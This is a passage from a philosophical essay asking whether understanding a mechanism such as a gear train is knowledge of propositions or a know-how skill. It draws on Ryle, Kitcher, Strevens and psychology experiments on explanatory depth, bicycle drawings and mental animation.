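Now suppose the printer made 50 mistakes. To reproduce the faulty table exactly, we could use the full rule and add 50 corrections of about ten characters each, five for the row number and five for the misprinted result. The total would be 600 characters, which is still tiny. This description also keeps the rule separate from the printer's errors. Wilkenfeld thinks this separation is the larger benefit of compression, because someone who looks for a pattern that fits every detail of the data will build its random errors into future predictions.

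One objection is that people can understand things without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he is late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long, yet she seems to have nothing to unpack. He agrees that she has some understanding, but says his wife has more, because she has sat through such meetings and can work out more about what makes them run late and how he probably felt. Someone who has memorized information can also understand it. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table by heart, but he also understands multiplication, because he could rebuild the table by repeated addition.

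Ruling out the wrong kinds of compression is harder. A computer can shorten the text of a proof by finding repeated strings of symbols, but this gives no insight into why the proof works. Wilkenfeld answers that people could hardly ever store a proof that way, and that his account concerns human understanding. That deals with ordinary cases, but only because human memory happens to be bad at this kind of compression. Someone whose memory worked like the computer's could regenerate the whole proof from a short code and still might not see why the system is sound.

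Valentine's *Gears in understanding* gives three tests for a person's model. The first is whether the person could rederive a fact after forgetting it, and the soundness student would fail this test. The second is how incoherent it would be to imagine that the model is accurate but that one variable has a different value. The third is how much, and how precisely, the person could infer if the model made a false prediction. If the last gear turned the wrong way, Piet could conclude that he had miscounted, or perhaps that one of the gears slides along a track instead of turning. Nora could conclude only that her engineer had made a mistake.

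The test about imagining a different value shows that people often understand less than they think. A spinning gyroscope hung by one end swings slowly round instead of falling. Most people can easily imagine it falling, even though Newton's laws rule that out, so their model of rotation is missing some connections. A model can also pass such tests and still be inaccurate. The person who wrongly believes that meshed gears turn the same way could easily rederive a gear's direction if he forgot it.

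### Methods that predict without explaining

A method can be general, short and reliable and still not explain anything. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres:

shadow = height ÷ tan 30° = 10 ÷ 0.577 ≈ 17.3

We can also calculate the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, by multiplying 17.3 by 0.577. The first calculation explains why the shadow is as long as it is, but this one gives the pole's height without explaining *why* it is that high. Both arguments satisfy Hempel's conditions for an explanation, and the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger used cases like this against him in the 1960s.

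A barometer raises a similar problem. A sailor who sees the reading fall may be able to predict a storm very reliably. But falling air pressure causes both the lower reading and the storm, and pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't bring any wind. The sailor can therefore have a repeatable method for predicting storms without knowing how they form.

Kitcher tries to exclude the shadow method by counting patterns. We already explain the sizes of towers, windows, organisms and mountain ranges by how they came about and what has happened to them since. The flagpole is 10 metres high because someone made it that high and nothing has shortened it. If we also derived heights from shadows, we would add a pattern but no new conclusions. If we used shadows instead, we would lose conclusions, because an object in the dark has no shadow.

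Someone defending explanations based on shadows could appeal to the shadow that an object *would* cast if a light shone on it. Kitcher replies that a thin sheet of glass would first need an opaque coating, the gut of an embryo would need unrolling, and a DNA molecule would need special treatment and irradiation. He thinks that "would cast a shadow" then covers many unrelated properties, so what looks like one pattern is really many. He concludes that we regard heights as the cause of shadows because our best-unified explanations run from heights to shadows. Most people would instead say that shadows don't explain heights because heights cause shadows.

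The gear train makes this hard to accept. Suppose a hand turns the first gear and the last gear makes two thirds of a turn. From that, we can calculate back through the contacts that the first gear made one full turn. This backward pattern covers the same trains as the forward one, takes the same number of steps and needs no strange properties. Kitcher could reply that the backward pattern is superfluous because we already have a pattern for explaining why the first gear turned, which is that something drove it. But someone who derived every earlier state of a machine from a later one could also do without that pattern. It isn't clear that this person would need more patterns or reach fewer conclusions, yet the derivations would not explain why the first gear turned.

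Compression doesn't settle the direction either, because the formula for the height is as short as the formula for the shadow. Wilkenfeld never claims that it does. He argues that understanding need not involve causes. In some contexts, for instance, understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly means grasping its role in starting the First World War. He accepts that if a "why" question asks for a cause, only causal information will answer it. This is a sensible reply, but it means that the shadow method fails because we asked for a cause, not because it compresses badly.

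Arithmetic provides an example in which the method, unlike the shadow method, runs in the right direction, from the numbers to their sum. To add 25 and 18, a pupil adds 5 and 8, writes down the 3 of 13, carries the one and gets 43. Valentine points out that the pupil can do this correctly with no idea what the one stands for. Such a pupil could easily imagine the procedure working without carrying. If he forgot the rule, he wouldn't notice that anything was missing, whereas someone who knew that the 13 contains a ten would have that ten left over after writing the 3, and would have to put it somewhere.

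### Following the mechanism's own steps

One way to repair the mastery account is to require that the method follow the steps by which the mechanism produces its result. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen come close to this in *Explanation*. They argue that logical deduction from laws does not capture how biologists reason about mechanisms. That reasoning has to represent how the mechanism actually operates, including what each component does and how these activities are related.

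Biologists often reason in this way with diagrams. In one of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's examples, a cell breaking down sugar makes a compound called pyruvate and turns it into acetyl-CoA for the next stage. If that stage can't use it all, the surplus builds up and inhibits the enzyme that makes pyruvate. A diagram can show this with an arrow back to an earlier step. But the diagram doesn't move, so the reader has to imagine what happens: acetyl-CoA accumulates, the enzyme slows down, the cell makes less pyruvate and then less acetyl-CoA, and the enzyme recovers. The psychologist Mary Hegarty calls this "mental animation". People lose track when many parts affect one another at once, so scientists then turn to scale models, equations or computer simulations.

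The requirement deals well with the earlier cases. Light passes the flagpole and reaches the ground around its shadow, but nothing about the shadow makes the pole 10 metres high. The barometer plays no part in producing the storm. In the gear train, the push goes from the first gear to the last, so the backward calculation doesn't follow it. The requirement also explains why a pupil who has only memorised the one-line formula doesn't understand the gear train, since the formula skips the middle gears.

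However, when Piet "follows the steps", he follows their order of *dependence*. The third gear turns because the second does, and the second because the first does. He can't be following the order in which the steps happen, because all three gears turn at practically the same time, while he considers them one after another, as people also do with pulleys in Hegarty's experiments. He also can't follow every step. He treats the teeth as rigid and ignores the forces inside the steel. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that the parts of a mechanism are often mechanisms themselves, which scientists can explain in turn. So a method follows a mechanism's steps only relative to some way of dividing it into parts, and a person may understand how a clock's gears drive its hands without understanding why steel is hard.

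Someone can also follow the steps blindly, like the pupil who carries the one and completes the addition procedure without understanding why it works. Similarly, suppose Piet gives a boy a row of numbers and tells him to start with 1, multiply by the first number divided by the second, change the sign, then do the same with the second and third numbers, and so on to the end. The boy doesn't know that the numbers are tooth counts or that the sign stands for a direction. His answers are all correct, and each line of his working corresponds to a contact between two gears, in the right order, but he understands nothing about gears.

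It seems he would also have to know what the steps stand for. He divides one tooth count by the other because each tooth of one gear pushes along one tooth of the next, and he changes the sign because two teeth in contact move the same way, which turns their gears in opposite directions. These are truths about the mechanism, and several are general conditionals, so the repair appears to bring back the propositional knowledge that the mastery account was meant to replace.

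One might reply that the boy needs a correct *representation* of the gears, which might be a picture. Bechtel and Abrahamsen deny that verbal descriptions have special status in explanations of mechanisms. They cite work by Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon on diagrams and texts that contain the same information but differ in how easily people can search them and draw inferences from them. Someone who vividly pictures one tooth pushing another may represent the contact correctly without being able to put it into words. Whether she knows a proposition depends partly on how strictly we use that term. Either way, she has to represent the gears correctly, so the mastery account must include a requirement of accuracy.

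Newman's *Refining the Inferential Model* keeps the propositions but adds a connection between them. It represents beliefs as "if–then" rules. For the gears, one rule would be "if the first gear turns clockwise, the second turns anticlockwise", and another "if the second turns anticlockwise, the third turns clockwise". Someone with both rules active in her mind knows the explanation, but she understands it only if an inference rule also couples them, so that the conclusion of the first triggers the second. Newman offers this as a sketch of how the mind might work and does not argue that it does work this way. The model can include everything on Nora's list, and the difference between her and Piet is in how the items are connected.

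Khalifa thinks this difference needs no special theory. As Newman reports his view, a person who understands knows that the explanation is true, that the thing it explains is true, and that some particular link between them is the correct one. The only abilities involved are ordinary reasoning skills. Newman objects with an example from his logic classes. One student accepts on authority that "not both A and B" entails "if A, then not B". She knows that the link is correct but doesn't see why. Another student sees that the two statements are true or false together in every case. Newman concludes that the second student has know-how that the first lacks.

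The example shows that the first student is missing something, but not that it must be know-how. She may not know that the two statements agree in every case, which is a further truth that someone could teach her. But she might accept that on trust too, like Grimm's pupil with the proof. The repaired mastery account is now very close to the best version of the propositional account, which required general conditionals about the parts and knowledge that the results follow from them. They still differ on whether a person has to be able to carry out the derivation or only to know that it works.

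## Does either view reduce to the other, or do both leave something out?

The remaining difference between the two accounts would disappear if being able to carry out a derivation consisted only in knowing a few more truths. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that no skill consists only in knowing truths. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how to apply it. Advice on which maxims to use would not solve the problem, because he would have to apply that advice too.

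Ryle turned this into a regress argument. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person first had to consider some truth about how to do it. Considering a truth can also be done intelligently or stupidly, so she would first have to consider another truth, about which truths to consider, and another before that, and she would never act. Ryle says that, in the same way, nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money.

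He also discusses a view that sounds much like the propositional account, on which knowing how to do something is knowing general conditionals of the form "whenever so and so, then such and such". He replies that a man might accept any number of these and still not know how to cook, while a girl might be a clever cook without ever having considered one. But understanding how an oven works doesn't make someone a good cook, so the reply counts against the propositional account only if understanding a mechanism is itself partly a skill.

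The regress arises only if people have to consider a truth before they can act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports Carl Ginet's objection that people can use their knowledge automatically. When a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, she shows that she knows this will open the door, but she needn't think about it.

David Löwenstein, in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*, defends a version of the argument without that assumption. He argues that people can apply their knowledge well or badly even when they do so automatically. When he happens to see a street sign, he reads it without intending to, but he is still exercising his knowledge of how to read. A person who knows thousands of truths also has to pick out the one that fits the situation, which the bad chess player fails to do. Jason Stanley answers that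 this triggering of knowledge is automatic and so is neither intelligent nor stupid. His answer seems to leave the difference between the two players unexplained.

### Knowing a way to do it

In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked. Part of their case comes from grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows the answer to a question, for example that the shop at the station sells them. Likewise, if she knows how to make pasta, she knows an answer to "How could I make pasta?", and one recipe is enough. In general, a person knows how to do something if there is some way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to do it. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) says that when people learn to swim, they learn the answer to "How could you swim?"

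But suppose your instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You could believe her and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that you have to think of the way under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as someone who can use it would. Critics have called this obscure, or complained that it brings in the ability it was supposed to explain. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it doesn't solve the problem. Stanley has tried to do without such modes by saying that a learner knows only how she could swim *after training*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, taken from Glick, in which a good swimmer loses her memory of how she swims. She could learn from a recording that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, and still not know how to swim.

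Carlotta Pavese has made practical modes less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations a system can already perform. On this view, a person thinks of a task practically when she represents it as a series of steps she can take.

If Nora's engineer points at Piet while he is silently working and says "That is a way you could find the answer", Nora learns a truth of the right form but is no more able to find the answer. If the engineer instead explains Piet's method in steps she can already carry out, such as counting teeth and dividing, she can use it at once, because the method requires no physical training. So Stanley and Williamson's view works better for derivations than for swimming. However, it works only because Nora can already count and divide, so it explains one ability by a piece of knowledge together with several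 simpler abilities.

Also, the truth Nora has learnt is about how *she* can get an answer, not about gears. The boy who multiplied the ratios without knowing that the numbers were tooth counts also knew a way to get the right answers. So even if all know-how is knowledge of facts, it doesn't follow that understanding a mechanism is knowing conditionals about its results. Similarly, in *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson (2017) holds that the dispute over knowledge-how is relevant to how a scientist's understanding relates to a musician's, but cannot settle that question.

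### Abilities for gaining knowledge

Emily Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that the dispute is beside the point because understanding involves the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge. To centre clay on a wheel, a potter has to learn how the clay feels, and no number of instructional videos guarantees that she will succeed. A good detective can tell which informants to trust, but using this ability gives him ordinary knowledge that something is so. Sullivan argues that each of the six abilities Hills requires is more like the detective's than the potter's. For instance, explaining why a house burnt down is answering a question, which anyone who knows what caused the fire can do. Hills also requires people to draw conclusions about similar cases. Sullivan thinks that knowledge already requires this, since a person who knows something would still get it right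 if conditions were slightly different. Khalifa's appeal to ordinary reasoning skills is similar.

Morita (2024) replies in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* that this confuses the abilities people need to gain knowledge with those that make up understanding. In his example, Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (slightly negative on one side and slightly positive on the other) because they are shaped like a pyramid. Her teacher recommended the book and it has good reviews, so she knows that what it says is true. Choosing the book took good judgement, but that judgement doesn't help her work out whether water, whose molecules are bent, is also polar. She may also be unable to tell that if ammonia molecules were flat, with the nitrogen atom in the middle of an equilateral triangle of hydrogen atoms, the pulls on the electrons would cancel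 and the molecules would not be polar. Bob, who has read the same book, can. Morita concludes that Bob understands why ammonia is polar, while Alice only knows why.

Morita seems right about Sullivan's appeal to slightly different conditions. Suppose a fire marshal tells a girl that 9-volt batteries started the fire. She may know this only if he would have told her something else had the cause been different. But she may still have no idea whether AA batteries would have been safe in the same box.

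Xingming Hu argues that even the simplest knowledge of causes involves answers to what-if questions. If a child says her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't, she doesn't really know that the push moved it. Morita agrees, but says the child needs the ability to answer such questions before she can know the cause, as part of having the concept of a cause. He notes that he can say a car crash near the station would have happened even if his cat had not sat on his keyboard. He has no idea what caused the crash, so his answer doesn't come from knowing the cause.

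Morita's other example of a deeper question is less convincing. Bob has learnt that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the earth's rotation. Morita thinks that if Bob can't say what happens to water going down a bathtub drain, he doesn't understand why typhoons turn as they do. To answer, Bob needs to know that the earth's rotation has a pronounced effect only on a very large scale, but a teacher could simply have told him this. Morita admits that his standard is high and that, at a low level, understanding why is often interchangeable with knowing the cause.

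Alice, like the boy in Pritchard's fire example, also knows only one "because" statement. Suppose the textbook also tells her that nitrogen pulls electrons towards itself from each hydrogen atom, and that equal pulls spread evenly around a flat molecule cancel. She then knows everything she needs to answer the question about flat ammonia. If she still can't answer it, that is because she doesn't put these truths together.

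### Achilles and the Tortoise

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll from 1895, describes someone who accepts every premise of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument from Euclid. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore asks it to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps.

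Carroll drew no moral from his story. Ryle retold it with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise, and concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to get from some truths to others, not having another piece of information.

Here is the same argument for a row of gears:

- (A) In any row with an odd number of gears, each on its own axle, the last gear turns the same way as the first.
- (B) This is such a row, with five gears, and the first is turning clockwise.
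- (Z) The last gear is turning clockwise.

Someone might know only the general rule for such rows of gears, of which A is a part. The rule entails the direction of the last gear in every row, but she gets the answer for the row in front of her only if she draws the conclusion, and accepting further conditionals doesn't guarantee that she will. So a person who uses what she knows about a mechanism has to make inferences, and making an inference is different from accepting another truth.

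It doesn't follow that she is missing any truth about gears, or any skill specific to understanding mechanisms. Nora needs this same minimal ability to use her list. If she hears that the first gear has made one clockwise turn, she must infer that the third has made two thirds of a turn. Even reading a result from a lookup table takes a step like this. The pupil who has only memorised the rule also has this ability, but lacks understanding.

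Perhaps the minimal ability comes with the knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a reply, which it traces to Stanley, that nobody grasps what "if" means without being disposed to reason with it. On this view, the pupil who never concludes anything hasn't really understood C. The theory of meaning behind this reply is controversial, but if it is right, anyone who knows a conditional can already take the simple step the Tortoise refuses to take.

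Longer derivations are harder to explain as knowledge of conditionals. A student may follow each step of a proof when someone points it out and still be unable to find the proof. With a row of gears, she can follow the order of the gears to see which contact to consider next, but in a cell, where the product of one reaction may slow down an earlier one, she has to decide which of the many truths she knows to use, and when. The mastery account has an advantage here because a method includes the order of its steps.

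### Reducing knowledge to know-how

Some philosophers have tried the opposite reduction and treated knowledge of facts as a kind of know-how. Ryle thought that knowing facts depends on knowing how to do things, because people have to know how to discover a truth and how to use it. He imagines that he has learnt a list of road distances by heart, including the distance from Oxford to Henley. Someone then tells him how far Henley is from Nettlebed, a village on the way, but he can't say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thinks we would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. He distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession", and Nora seems to have only museum-possession of what is on her list.

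Ryle's verdict on the road distances seems too harsh, since a person can know a distance and be bad at subtraction. But Stephen Hetherington goes further than Ryle, claiming that knowing a fact *is* knowing how to do various things, such as stating it accurately and basing decisions on it. He and Gualtiero Piccinini link this claim to neuroscience in *Knowing That as Knowing How*. They hold that to know a fact is to know how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, guide action by it and store traces of it. They argue that brains do this by building internal models. In the visual cortex, for example, neighbouring groups of cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The brain also represents what is probably in the blind spot, where the eye has no receptors, by extrapolating from the surrounding area.

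They limit their case to the basic knowledge of the world that most animals have, and leave scientific theories and models for later work. But suppose it holds for all knowledge. Then Nora's knowledge of her list is also know-how, and she and Piet know how to do different things. We would still have to ask which kind of know-how amounts to understanding gears.

Löwenstein argues that this reduction leads to a regress too. In his view, knowing how to do something is more than being able to do it. A person's body digests food and corrects many of its own faults, but the person doesn't know how to digest, because none of this depends on understanding what digestion requires. Someone who knows how to do a thing has some idea of what counts as doing it well, and therefore knows some facts about it. If knowing those facts were itself only know-how, it would require knowing further facts, and so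 on. He concludes that know-how and propositional knowledge are distinct, that each requires the other, and that neither is more basic.

A critic could answer that a cook who tastes the soup and adds salt isn't acting blindly, even if she couldn't state a single condition for good soup. For derivations, though, Löwenstein's claim is hard to deny. Piet wants to find out which way a gear will turn, so to know how to do this well he has to know that skipping a contact would give him the wrong direction. Williams (2008) concludes in *Propositional knowledge and know-how* that know-how sometimes consists in propositional knowledge and sometimes doesn't. This also fits the gears fairly well. Knowing how to find a result in a printed table may be little more than knowing which row to read, while tracing the motion through an unfamiliar gear train takes more.

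### Two students

Michael Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes two students who know a correct explanation and get the standard answers right, but who still seem to lack something. The first studies biology. Simple models of a population assume that any member is equally likely to mate with any other. In reality animals often mate with their neighbours, which leads to more inbreeding and makes gene variants die out by chance sooner than the model predicts. Biologists often keep the simple model and put in a smaller number than the real one, the "effective population". There are different formulas for different circumstances. A standard textbook one, for groups with unequal numbers of breeding males and females, is

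effective population = 4 × males × females ÷ (males + females)

With 10 males and 90 females, this gives 3,600 ÷ 100 = 36. So a group of 100 loses genetic variety by chance about as fast as an ideal group of 36, because half of the next generation's genes have to come from only ten fathers. Strevens's student has learnt such formulas by rote, together with the conditions for using each, and applies them correctly. But he doesn't see why he has to use a number other than the group's actual size.

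The second student is learning Newton's laws. A block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but it moves along the slope because the slope pushes on it too. The block presses on the slope, and by Newton's third law the slope presses back just as hard, at right angles to its surface. If the block weighs 10 newtons and the slope is at 30 degrees, the slope pushes with about 8.7 newtons, and this push and gravity add up to 5 newtons along the slope. Beginners find this hard to accept because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything, so they leave the force out or add arrows almost at random until the total looks right. Strevens's student has practised enough to draw the arrow for the slope's push correctly whenever a question is about a slope, but doesn't really see why it belongs there.

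Strevens says that neither student lacks knowledge, since each has learnt a correct explanation from a reliable teacher. A defender of the propositional account will object that the biology student doesn't know that the smaller number makes up for the false assumption about mating. Strevens answers that the student might also memorise a definition of effective population and repeat it when asked, but have no idea how to use it in his problem sets.

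According to Strevens, the two students lack a firm grasp of one property in the explanation, and to grasp a property is to be able to recognise instances of it. He counts any inference to the conclusion that "this is one of those" as recognition, so one can recognise 41 as a prime number, or recognise from observations that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy. A person's grasp is better the more accurate she is and the wider the range of instances she can recognise without help. The biology student can find the effective population in the circumstances he has memorised but not in many others. The physics student can find the slope's push but not the corresponding force in an unfamiliar set-up. When the idea "clicks", she can draw the force arrows in almost any set-up, and Strevens holds that her new grasp is this new ability.

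Being able to recognise a property isn't enough to grasp it. Suppose mathematicians call a prime number between 15 and 30 a "thrime". Someone who doesn't know this learns only that the word refers to a property shared by exactly 17, 19, 23 and 29. He can then recognise every thrime, but he has little idea what a thrime is. Strevens therefore adds that whatever enables a person to think about a property must also be what enables her to recognise it. This man uses the word to think about thrimes and the list to recognise them, so he hardly grasps what they are. The list is a small lookup table, and the revised account explains well why memorising it doesn't help him grasp the property.

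The requirement that nobody help is more doubtful. Strevens applies it to the workers who once scanned photographs from particle experiments and could spot a proton's track without knowing any physics. He says they don't grasp what a proton is because they couldn't have made the photographs. He admits that by this standard there may be parts of modern science that no single scientist firmly grasps. But he may not need such a strict requirement, because his revised account already deals with the scanners, who think about protons using a word they got from physicists and recognise them by a pattern of lines.

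The account also leaves out part of what it takes to understand a mechanism. Someone might recognise every axle, contact and change of direction in a train of forty gears and still lose track halfway through. Strevens says that grasping an explanation also involves recognising the structure that holds its parts together, but he leaves the details for later and treats grasp as only a first step.

Still, the gap in the account is different from the one in Carroll's story. The Tortoise has the rule and knows that it applies but doesn't draw the conclusion, whereas Strevens's students can draw conclusions from their rules but can't tell which rule applies in a new situation. For example, someone who knows the general rule for a row of gears perfectly will misapply it unless she notices that two gears are fixed together on the middle axle. Piet's method also depends on recognition. Two wheels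 joined by an ordinary belt turn in the same direction, so he will wrongly reverse the motion if he treats the belt as another contact between gears.

Someone could tell her about the double gear and him about the belt, which would give each of them another truth to know. But nobody can list every arrangement in advance, and a general warning about belts helps only a person who can recognize one. Sullivan could fairly say that this takes only an ordinary ability to gain knowledge. Still, a person needs that ability to understand a gear train she has not seen before, however many truths about gears she has already learnt.

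## What do experiments show about how people understand devices?

Psychologists can help answer whether real people have anything like Piet's method, or even Nora's list. They have tested people on zips, bicycles, pulleys and gears, and one of their best-known findings is that people often understand such things less well than they think.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported a series of experiments. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote explanations of four of these, trying to give every step in the causal chain. They also answered a question that required understanding the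 mechanism to get right, and read an expert's explanation, before rating themselves a final time. Across several versions of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In two of their studies the drop was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary).

People were less overconfident about film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta. People who explain how to make chocolate chip cookies, for example, don't usually rate their knowledge lower afterward. One likely reason is that such knowledge is easier to check. Someone trying to remember the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't, but she has no equally quick way to tell whether she could explain how a sewing machine works.

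Rozenblit and Keil also found that people's first ratings were higher for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. Perhaps people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. But Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that devices with mostly visible parts tend to have fewer parts, so they may be easier to understand. People may also mistake knowledge of a device's purpose for knowledge of its workings.

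The illusion of explanatory depth fits both accounts of understanding. On the propositional account, a person who tries to explain a sewing machine discovers that she doesn't know enough truths about it. On the mastery account, she discovers that she can't reason from the turning wheel to the finished stitch. Comparisons with other kinds of knowledge don't decide between the accounts either. People judge their understanding of devices less accurately than their knowledge of capitals or recipes, but defenders of both accounts can explain this. A defender of the propositional account can say that the truths about a device are connected, while capitals are separate facts, and a defender of the mastery account can say that understanding a device takes a method for reaching conclusions, which a recipe doesn't provide.

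The effect seems solid. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in all. It is less clear what the fall in ratings means. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. The ratings also fell for the five devices they hadn't explained. In a second experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell, though only about half as much as those of people who had explained a device. A third experiment, with 264 people, mixed devices with natural phenomena and political questions, and trying to explain one thing still lowered people's ratings of the others.

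So someone who fails to explain a zip may become less confident that she understands snow, even though thinking about zips can't have shown her a particular gap in her knowledge of snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that one failure may remind people how little they know in general, or that the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence. Ratings might also fall because people take "understanding" in a looser sense the first time. To guard against this, the second experiment's instructions told participants from the start to consider whether they could explain the causal chain, and the ratings still fell.

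All of these experiments measure how well people *think* they understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's results to argue that this sense of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding, as de Regt also held. An incomplete explanation also doesn't prove that the person who gave it had an illusion of understanding. A mechanic who knows that she can't explain why steel is hard has no illusion about how well she understands engines. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, notes that even scientific explanations always leave something out, and recommends that scientists treat them as provisional.

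### Drawing a bicycle

The psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested what people know about a device more directly. She gave 81 people, mostly psychology students, prospective students and their parents, an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. They then chose the position of each part from four pictures, so that nobody would fail just by drawing badly. Most of them rarely or never cycled, but nearly everyone in Britain has seen plenty of bicycles, and almost all the infrequent cyclists in her studies had learnt to ride. Even so, 44% made at least one serious mistake when drawing and 40% when choosing pictures.

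The most common mistake in the drawings was to put the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Other people drew a frame that joined the front and back wheels, which would make steering impossible.

Lawson then gave another 94 people a heavy hint by telling them to think about what the pedals and chain do, why the frame has its shape and how a rider steers. The hint didn't help. In this group, 60% made a mistake in the drawing and 55% in the choice of pictures. The group included more women, who made more mistakes than men in both groups, but neither sex did better with the hint than without it. Among 68 keen cyclists, only 9% made a mistake in the drawing and 13% in the choice of pictures.

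Someone with a good method for working out what a bicycle does could have caught the mistake with the chain just by imagining the handlebars turning and the front wheel swinging to one side. Many people evidently didn't do this, even after Lawson had told them to think about steering. This makes it doubtful that people automatically acquire such a method for the devices around them. But it is equally strong evidence that they don't know, or don't think of, the conditional "if the chain went round the front wheel, the bicycle would be hard to steer".

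Lawson also tested 58 non-experts who could look at a real bicycle while they answered, and only 16% made a mistake in the drawing. Some may simply have copied what they saw. Others may understand a bicycle quite well once they can see it, because they can follow the motion from the pedals to the chain to the back wheel. The drawing test depends heavily on remembering where the parts go, whereas a method of derivation starts from the parts. So someone could do badly in Lawson's test and still be good at working out what a machine in front of her will do.

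Keil thinks people manage with very little knowledge of mechanisms. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he describes their explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that professional scientists may not be so different. *Running on Empty?* similarly describes people as noticing causal patterns far above the level of mechanisms and relying on experts for the details. For example, a cyclist who knows that pedalling harder makes her go faster, and that a bicycle shop can fix a slipping chain, rarely needs to know more.

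### Running a machine in the mind

Mary Hegarty's experiments on "mental animation", from the early 1990s, examined how people reach an answer when they can see all the parts. Participants looked at a diagram of ropes and pulleys and decided whether a statement about it was true, for example that a particular pulley turns clockwise when someone pulls the rope. The further that pulley was from the pull in the chain of causes, the longer they took and the more mistakes they made. Hegarty also recorded where they looked, which was mostly at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the chain, and much less at the parts after it.

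People seem to have worked through the system one piece at a time, starting from the pull, much as Piet does with his gears. If they had remembered the answers or pictured the whole system moving at once, the pulley's position in the chain should have made little difference. Of the experiments here, this one fits the mastery account best.

However, a person who reasoned from one conditional to the next would also need more time for a longer chain. She might think "if this rope moves left, the first pulley turns anticlockwise", then use that result to work out what the next rope does. Newman's model of coupled "if–then" rules would predict the same delays. Hegarty and Valerie Sims later found that holding a spatial pattern in memory disrupted people's reasoning about pulleys more than holding verbal material did. That suggests that people partly picture the motion and don't just recite rules.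 But this finding concerns how people represent the pulleys, and a defender of the propositional account can accept that people know some truths through pictures.

People solving problems about gears often stop imagining the motion. In 1996 Daniel Schwartz and John Black reported experiments in which people worked out which way the last gear in a row would turn. At first many traced the motion of each gear in turn with their hands. After several problems, some noticed that only the number of gears mattered. They could then answer without following the motion, by counting the gears or seeing whether the number was odd or even. When they met an unfamiliar kind of problem, they tended to go back to imagining the gears.

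This switch makes it harder to infer a person's understanding from her response times. Someone who has discovered the odd–even rule answers quickly and no longer follows the mechanism's steps, yet she surely still understands the gears. A pupil who learned the rule from a teacher and has no idea why it works might answer just as fast. The discovery can be described as learning a new general conditional, in line with the propositional account, or as finding a shorter method, in line with the mastery account.

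The difference between the discoverer and the pupil appears when the rule no longer applies. Suppose three gears form a triangle, each meshing with the other two. Someone who relies on the rule for a row will say that the third gear turns the same way as the first, because three is an odd number. Tracing the motion shows that none of the gears can turn. If the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise and the third clockwise, but the third would then push the first anticlockwise. The discoverer has an advantage here because she can still trace the motion, as she did before she found the rule. One could also say that she knows why the rule holds and therefore when it doesn't, which brings back the question of whether that knowledge is anything more than her ability to trace the motion.

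People also reason through steps that they can't easily picture. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, describe experiments by Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman in which people judge how likely a smoker is to have damaged lungs. Their estimate goes up if they learn that the smoker has damaged blood vessels, but stays the same if they learn that the smoker is short of money. They appear to assume that smoking harms both the lungs and the blood vessels by damaging cells, so damaged blood vessels are evidence of the cell damage that would also harm the lungs. Smoking causes money trouble differently, through the price of cigarettes. People fill in a step between cause and effect that nobody has mentioned. They could do this by following the process in their minds or by knowing a few conditionals about cells, and their estimates would be the same either way.

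### When do people say that they understand?

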